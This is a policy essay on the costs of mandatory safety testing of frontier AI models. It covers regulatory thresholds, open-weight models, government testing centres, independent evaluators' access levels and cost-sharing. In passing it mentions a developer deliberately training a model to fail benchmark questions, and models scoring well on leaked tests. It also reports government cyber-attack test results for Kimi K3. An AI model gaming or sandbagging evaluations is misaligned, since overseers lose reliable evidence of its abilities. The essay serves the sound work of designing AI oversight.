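David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, says they would, in an attack on proposals from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for mandatory testing for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. On 30 November he proposed that government agencies or licensed outside organisations carry out the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει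 όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

The argument against such rules has five premises:

1. The rules would cover companies far behind the leaders.
2. Those companies would pay roughly as much for each test as the leaders do.
3. Rich companies can absorb the cost and small ones can't, so the leaders gain an advantage.
4. Compulsory testing would create a queue and slow down every release.
5. The leading companies want the rules because they would gain from them.

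The evidence for the first premise is the threshold in a bill that Anthropic drafted, which treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. David Sacks wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts today's leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold.

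He is right that the threshold is low. In the table above, it falls at a training run costing $33 million, compared with $3.3 billion for a leading model. "Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, though, since most start-ups build products on other companies' models. Even at the rate of hardware improvement used above, the cost of that $33 million run would take almost four years to fall to $10 million. For start-ups, the threshold could matter less than whether a company has to retest another developer's model after modifying it.

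The second and third premises are well supported. Amodei also wants independent assessors to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. If developers had to pay for two assessors at $300,000 each, the total would be 3% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 million and about 0.001% for one that brings in $65 billion.

Rich companies can also absorb delays more easily. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks to strengthen its security and alignment. It announced the delay less than two weeks after a stock-market listing that raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A start-up with enough cash for one year would use about 12% of it in six weeks.

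Sacks calls the proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait for their licences. He says the aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article in his favour, quotes these remarks. The history of drug regulation gives him some support. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a similar approval system for AI, says that a 1938 law gave the US drug regulator 60 days to reject an unsafe drug and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. The proposal lists the regulatory burden among its five main challenges. It also assumes there will be few models to approve because dangerous ones are so expensive to train, but that becomes less true as training gets cheaper.

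But Anthropic's draft differs from drug approval. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). A queue would form only if models arrived faster than testers could handle them, which is more likely with a low threshold and less likely if more testers are licensed.

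The fifth premise is about motives, and others besides Sacks have raised it. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe says that many views on AI safety are "very genuinely held", but that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic have commercial interests at stake because cheaper rivals are catching up. A conflict of interest is a good reason to let somebody else choose the threshold, but it doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary.

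*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval system. A small developer would then pay nothing to a regulator in advance. But if a developer worth $50 million causes $1 billion in damage, it goes bankrupt and its victims bear most of the loss, so liability gives it less reason to test than it gives a rich developer with the same model. Amodei would keep liability alongside compulsory testing, so a company that passed its tests could still face a lawsuit.

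### What happens when small developers are exempt

Legislators can prevent most of this burden by exempting small companies. California, New York and Illinois place their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. At that size even the most expensive programme takes 3.6% of revenue, so these laws don't force a developer to spend 91% of its revenue on testing. A threshold based only on computing would not exempt developers with low revenue.

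But a model from an exempt company can be just as dangerous as one from a large company. The best evidence concerns open-weight models, which both small and large companies develop. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that these models were just over four months behind the leading closed American models, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI had also estimated a lag of about four months in May, and in July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months on cyber tasks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives an older estimate of six months to a year.

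Some tests take longer than a four-month lag between leading closed models and open-weight models of similar ability. The Cambridge laboratory trial took about eight months from its first session to publication. By the time a similar trial showed that a leading closed model was dangerous, comparable open-weight models might already have been available for months.

Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shows how close the competition is. In July 2026 the UK institute and CAISI tested it on the 32-step network attack described earlier. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

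| | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the 32 steps | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Most severe type of exploit achieved, out of 41 browser-engine flaws | 0 | About 20 |

An open-weight model completed the attack only about three months after the first closed one. One success in ten attempts is weak evidence, since the true success rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. Kimi K3 also did far worse than the leading models at exploiting flaws in the browser engine. But the testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the table suggests. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

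The case also shows that a government can test a model without placing a legal duty on its developer. The two institutes published their assessment a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. But the assessment covered cyber ability, which can be tested quickly, and a week is too short for most of the work on CBRN risks.

Legislators could instead require a cheap screening of every model above a computing threshold, and expensive tests only for those with worrying results. This fits the advice of Heim and Koessler, who would use computing as a first filter and decide on safeguards after closer study. At the low prices for the basic programme, a developer with two releases a year would pay $79,000 annually for shared CBRN question sets, short cyber challenges and a hosted sandbox. Adding one full-time manager brings the total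 to $379,000, or 1.9% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 million a year.

Screening would make testing affordable for most small developers, but one whose model scored badly would need a full testing programme it can't pay for. It would have to find outside help, limit access to the model or hold it back. If the screening is accurate, the barrier to entry that opponents of testing rules see here would stop only companies that can't find out whether a model that scored badly is safe to release.

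### Why open-weight models need more testing

After release, a developer that keeps its weights private can still repair a safeguard, ban a user or shut the model down. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot do any of this for copies that other people hold. An open-weight developer therefore has to find some problems before release that a closed developer could find and fix later.

Other people can also retrain the model to remove its refusals or teach it harmful skills, so the developer has to test retrained versions as well as the one it plans to publish.

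Zhang reports that OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It tested how well they resisted tampering and compared their biology skills with other models'. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models were within five points of a human expert's estimated score. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological risk, though other open-weight models already performed about as well.

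An open-weight developer saves some money because it has less reason to test filters that anyone can remove. The table's estimate is based on the cheapest basic programme, adapted for two releases a year. It assumes that three engineers spend four weeks per release retraining the model to be more dangerous, and five biologists then test it for two weeks. It also includes a $1 million laboratory trial every second year, because the developer can't assume the model is dangerous and rely on safeguards instead.

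| Yearly item | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets, first expert tests, cyber tests, sandbox and management | $499,000 | $499,000 |
| Red-teaming of safeguards | $384,000 | $0 |
| Retraining the model and testing it again | $0 | $264,000 |
| Laboratory trial | $0 | $500,000 |
| Total | $883,000 | $1,263,000 |

The open-weight programme costs 43% more than the closed one. For a developer with $20 million in revenue, that is 6.3% of revenue instead of 4.4%. Without the trial, the open-weight programme would be cheaper, so the comparison depends on how much evidence the developer wants before releasing weights it cannot recall. The table excludes the computing needed to retrain the model, which could be expensive for a very large one.

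It is hard to know how much retraining is enough. Zhang suggests that developers first describe in writing the attackers they have in mind, including their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. A test that imitates one novice with a few weeks is much cheaper than one that imitates a state weapons programme. The choice of attackers matters less for a closed model, because its developer can tighten access if it has underestimated them.

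More spending may still not establish that a model is safe. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Canadian institute Mila, told the country's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang notes that even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. An open-weight developer with far less money is unlikely to get a clearer answer about a model of similar ability.

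### Couldn't pay, or chose not to?

A developer that publishes no test results may still have run tests. Mistral AI, a French start-up, supports the European Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues explain, so the office may know more about their testing than the public does.

Published results can also come from someone other than the developer. OpenAI's biology comparison included models from Moonshot and from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund. The comparison is evidence of what those models could do, but not of what their developers had tested. In its release notes for Kimi K3, Moonshot warns that the model may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits. That warning concerns reliability and isn't a test result for cyber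 or CBRN risks. Kimi K3's safeguards failed in the government test, but this doesn't show whether Moonshot had tested them, because it could have missed the weakness, found it and accepted it, or never looked.

A developer's size helps show whether it doesn't test because it lacks the money or because it lacks the will. Xiaomi, which develops open-weight models, also sells tens of billions of dollars' worth of phones and cars a year, so it could easily pay for a $1 million laboratory trial. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, might have to give up other research to pay for the same trial. Start-ups like Mistral and Moonshot fall somewhere in between, depending on how much their investors will fund.

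Many gaps in companies' written safety commitments have little to do with money. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, although writing down a limit costs far less than running a trial. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, and the much smaller Cohere both scored 25% on having an executive responsible for risk. A company that adopted the best existing practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

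When a developer skips a test, the test's cost is often the best clue to whether the developer couldn't afford it or chose not to run it. A company that can train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model can afford $79,000 for a year of screening, so if it doesn't screen its models, it probably chose not to. A developer with $20 million in revenue probably can't afford a $4.2 million trial to detect a doubling of novices' success.

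## Who else could do or pay for the testing?

A small developer doesn't have to buy every test itself. Governments already test some models at public expense, and independent evaluators test others. Developers can also pool money for tests they all need, or share a secure facility that would be too expensive for one company.

| | Government testing centres | Independent evaluators | Industry pooling | Shared secure facilities |
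|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Mostly developers | Member companies and charities | Mostly taxpayers |
| Who can use it | Mainly leading developers | Developers that can pay or that interest the evaluator | Members, and others if the tests are open | Developers whose models need classified tests |
| Capacity | Small in the US, larger in Britain | Small teams with little time | Good for question sets and trials, poor for testing individual models | Rooms and cleared staff exist, but do other work too |
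| Independence | From developers, less so from politicians | Weak while developers control access | Weak if members choose the tests | From developers, less so from the sponsoring agency |
| Access to secrets | Classified information, and often reduced-safeguard models | Whatever the developer allows | Little | Classified information, and perhaps model weights |

Under all four, the developer still has to supply the model, support the testers and repair whatever they find.

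### What public money would buy

CAISI, the federal testing centre, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Those figures come from an Associated Press story by Garance Burke, which ABC News published on 8 November 2026 as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's 2026 total at $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years.

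Britain's science department, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for UK AISI in 2025–26 and £60 million a year for the next four years, to maintain current operations. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If it spread that money over the three full years left in the plan, the institute would have £100 million a year.

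The table divides each sum by the cost of the full programmes priced earlier, which is $3.6 million to $18.1 million for one developer with two releases a year. It converts pounds to dollars at the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, where £120 million is $161 million.

| Source of money | Sum | Full programmes at the high price | Full programmes at the low price |
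|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's yearly appropriation | $10 million | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| The president's request for CAISI, 2027 | $27 million | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| IFP's "equipped" CAISI, yearly | $84 million | 4.6 | 23.5 |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | 5.5 | 28.0 |
| UK AISI's yearly plan | $81 million | 4.4 | 22.6 |
| UK AISI's extra money | $161 million | 8.9 | 45.1 |
| New York's university centre | $55 million | 3.0 | 15.4 |

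The $100 million figure comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Even if Congress authorised that much every year, it would have to appropriate the money separately. Another House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling allowed.

A testing centre can't spend its whole budget on tests. Of the $84 million that IFP thinks CAISI needs, $24.6 million would go to developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million to monitoring AI progress and running the tests. Together, these amounts would pay for two to eleven full programmes. But a centre can use the same questions and cyber ranges on many companies' models, so it should get more testing for its money than developers who each test their own.

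New York's $55 million is harder to compare because it isn't a yearly budget. The Paypers describes it as "donations and capital" for a new centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced models and help the state review developers' safety frameworks. Spread over five years, it would come to $11 million a year, about the same as CAISI gets, though some of it may go on buildings. California may need something similar, as Scott Singer and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* that the state will have to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

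### Free tests mostly go to companies that could pay

CAISI's five agreements are with some of the world's best-funded AI developers. A British minister told Parliament in March 2026 that UK AISI also works with "leading AI developers" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Focusing on these developers makes sense if the aim is to test the most dangerous models first, but it does little to lower a small developer's testing costs.

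Small developers benefit from what the centres give away. Anyone can use Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, and a company that builds on a published model can learn from a government's test results. But in June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI's staff kept testing, and in July CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3. In November, though, the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing.

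A free testing service risks having a queue. DSIT (2026) reports that UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. If a test took ten people four weeks, the institute could run ten at once, but only if all its technical staff worked on testing instead of research. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs CAISI about $350,000 a year including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people for a year, enough to run two such tests at a time, if none of the money went on computing.

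If three developers finished their models in the same week, one of them would have to wait four weeks. For the hypothetical developer that loses $1 million per day of delay, the wait would cost $28 million, nearly three times CAISI's appropriation. Large developers therefore have a commercial reason to want a bigger testing centre. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

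Developers don't pay government testers' salaries, but the testers do depend on politicians. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this arrangement could lead the centre to soften its findings to please the industry, while others hope it will bring more money.

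Britain's institute has had more stable funding, but a new government is breaking up its parent department. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected any such reorganisation to take 12 months, a period he compared to three generations of frontier models.

### Three levels of access for outside evaluators

An independent evaluator can add capacity without waiting for Congress. What it can find depends on what the developer lets it see. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, based on the European Code of Practice and on what companies have already provided:

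| Level | What evaluators get | When it suits | Developer's staff cost (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | They question the model, including a version with fewer refusals, read its reasoning and get basic information about training and safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models | $24,000: two engineers at half time for four weeks |
| AL2, "grey-box" | They can also retrain the model on their own data, see how likely it was to give each answer and watch how its filters respond | Models with much greater abilities | $72,000: three engineers for four weeks |
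| AL3, "white-box" | They can also inspect and change the model's internal workings, and read the full internal test reports | Cases where the release depends on the result | $180,000: five staff for six weeks |

Charnock and colleagues list staff time, security and possible delay as costs to a developer, but do not put a price on them. The staffing in the table is assumed, and computing would cost extra.

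At every level, the evaluators would get at least 20 business days, more than outside testers have usually had. If the model were otherwise ready for release, waiting those four weeks would cost the hypothetical developer $28 million, or 389 times the staff cost of AL2. Starting the outside tests early would avoid most of that cost.

Deeper access can also make a short test more informative. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 70% of the time. An evaluator who asks it 100 times will typically get an estimate within about nine percentage points of that figure. An evaluator who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each option may be able to read off the 70% after asking once. This works less well for long answers, and designing a new test still takes time.

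The security risk rises with the level of access. With enough access, an evaluator could work out parts of a model's design or learn how to get past its filters. An evaluator who works for several developers might also accidentally pass one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think that developer-controlled connections, secure enclaves and confidentiality agreements can manage most of these risks, and they consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

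A small developer may find it harder to free up staff for testing than to pay them. Appointing one person to deal with the evaluators would help, as would standard terms, so that each company doesn't have to negotiate its own.

### Who can dismiss the evaluator?

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access. Being paid by developers makes evaluators more dependent on them. An evaluator with five clients that each pay $500,000 a year would lose a fifth of its income if it fell out with one of them. The developer could hire another evaluator or release the model without one.

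In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). The two embedded assessors priced earlier would cost a developer $600,000 a year, but they could start work during training and might save the developer far more than that by reducing delays.

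Embedding evaluators with a developer gives them better access but doesn't by itself make them more independent. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, La Nación's fuller version of the Associated Press story, notes that companies can still limit evaluators' access or stop using them. Evaluators who work beside the developer's staff every day may also come to see problems the way the company does.

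A fixed contract would help if it set the evaluators' access before anyone knew the results and let them publish without the company's approval. Developers could also pay a separate body that chooses the evaluators. The draft Great American AI Act called for CAISI to license and oversee the outside firms, according to DLA Piper, but developers would still have hired them.

### What developers can share

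The Frontier Model Forum's members already pool some money, as they did for the virology questions and the Cambridge trial. Pooling makes sense for work that isn't specific to one company's model.

The shared costs in the cheapest full programme are the private question set, the laboratory trial and the new cyber range. In the expensive programme, they also include a paper study, human timings for the cyber tasks and unpublished software flaws. The table assumes that ten developers split these costs equally and that their models are similar enough for one trial to inform decisions about all of them.

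| Yearly cost for one developer | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Full programme bought alone | $3.6 million | $18.1 million |
| The part that developers could share | $0.9 million | $8.5 million |
| Full programme when ten share | $2.8 million | $10.4 million |

Sharing cuts the cost of the more expensive programme by 42% and of the cheaper one by 22%. A developer with $20 million in revenue would still have to spend 14% of it on the cheaper programme. Most of the remaining cost is for red-teaming, repairs and managers' salaries, which companies can't easily share.

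A private question set is more likely to leak when more organisations hold it. If each of 20 holders had a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 33%. Replacing a $483,000 set would cost each holder about $24,000, so sharing would still save money. The greater danger is a leak that nobody notices. If the questions got into training data, every model trained on that data could score well because it had already seen them, or a developer could deliberately train its model to fail them. One organisation could reduce the risk by keeping the questions and running the test for everyone, though this could create another queue.

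Members may also choose tests that suit them. A company whose model is weak in radiological safety has little reason to vote for a radiological study. Public funders or outside scientists could choose some of the tests, even if companies paid for all of them.

### Do outside testers lack the clearances?

Representative Josh Gottheimer, as MeriTalk reported, thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

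He is probably right about most commercial evaluators. But the US government also has federally funded research and development centres, which are outside organisations that work for federal agencies under long-term agreements. In October 2026 Mingyan Liu proposed using them to assess models under Executive Order 14409, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. She names centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they have worked on AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from AI developers.

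The two positions are compatible. Liu would have the centres check the evidence and leave the final decision to cleared federal agencies. She accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but thinks the cost is manageable because the centres already have contracts with the Defense Department.

The centres may not have the capacity to carry out the proposal. A centre may have a secure room and cleared engineers, but those engineers may be busy with other projects, and few may know how to get the best performance out of a frontier model. The executive order covers only cyber ability, so using the centres for CBRN tests would require a broader arrangement and different specialists.

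The centres' independence is also limited. Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose and pay the new assessors. The assessors could catch technical errors, but they might hesitate to tell the department that its whole benchmark was poor.

A purpose-built centre would cost much more. An earlier memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposes an enlarged CAISI with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The centre would run some tests on an isolated network secure enough to hold model weights, and could run the rest on computers at the Energy Department's laboratories.

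If the set-up cost were spread over ten years, the total would be $83 million to $183 million a year. At 40 models a year, that is $2.1 million to $4.6 million per model, including the centre's research and emergency work. The cost per model would double if only 20 arrived. The memo estimates that the centre would need 128 to 512 advanced chips. At an assumed $40,000 each, these would cost at most about $20 million, so most of the set-up money would have to go on other things, such as the building and its security.

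### How far could a small developer's bill fall?

The table starts with the cheapest full programme, for a developer that has $20 million in revenue and releases two models a year. Each later row keeps the earlier changes and adds one more.

| Change | Developer's yearly cost | Share of revenue | Who bears the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.6 million | 18% | |
| Government runs the CBRN red-teaming and cyber tests for free, in its own facilities | $2.6 million | 13% | Taxpayers |
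| Ten developers share a private question set and a laboratory trial | $2.0 million | 10% | The other nine developers |
| The second release reuses the first one's results | $1.7 million | 9% | Nobody, unless the models turn out to differ |
| One manager runs the programme instead of three | $1.1 million | 6% | Nobody, if the programme is simple enough |

Free government testing saves developers the most money but needs a way to ration places. A centre could reserve a few places for small developers whose models score badly in a cheap screening. Without this rule, its staff would probably keep choosing the leading models.

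Reusing test results saves money and time, and the European Code already allows it in place of some outside evaluations. But small changes can add up. If each of five updates scores 5% higher than the version before it, the fifth scores 28% higher than the tested model. A developer should therefore compare each update with the last fully tested model. A start-up that modifies another company's model can reuse that company's test results only if it checks whether its changes weakened the safeguards or added a dangerous skill.

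Fees that rise with revenue could cover much of the remaining cost. If three developers with revenues of $60 billion, $500 million and $20 million shared the cost of a $36 million testing fund in proportion to their revenue, they would pay $35.7 million, $297,000 and $12,000 respectively. Each would pay about 0.06% of its revenue, far below the 0.5% limit in California's proposed ballot initiative.

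The smallest developer, paying $12,000 a year, would have little reason to limit how many minor versions it submitted, so the fund would need to cap free tests or charge a modest fee for extra ones. The largest developer would supply 99% of the money. If it paid voluntarily, it could threaten to stop after a bad result, so the fee would have to be compulsory and someone other than that developer would have to choose the tests.

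Companies' gifts to public testers raise the same problem. IFP supports a foundation through which industry and charities could help fund NIST's work, but wants Congress to keep paying for CAISI's core tasks. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £165 million for a national AI biosecurity initiative. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), so their contribution could be worth more than the government's. Credits probably cost a developer less to provide than their list price. A public body that relies on them could find it harder to criticise the companies that supply them.
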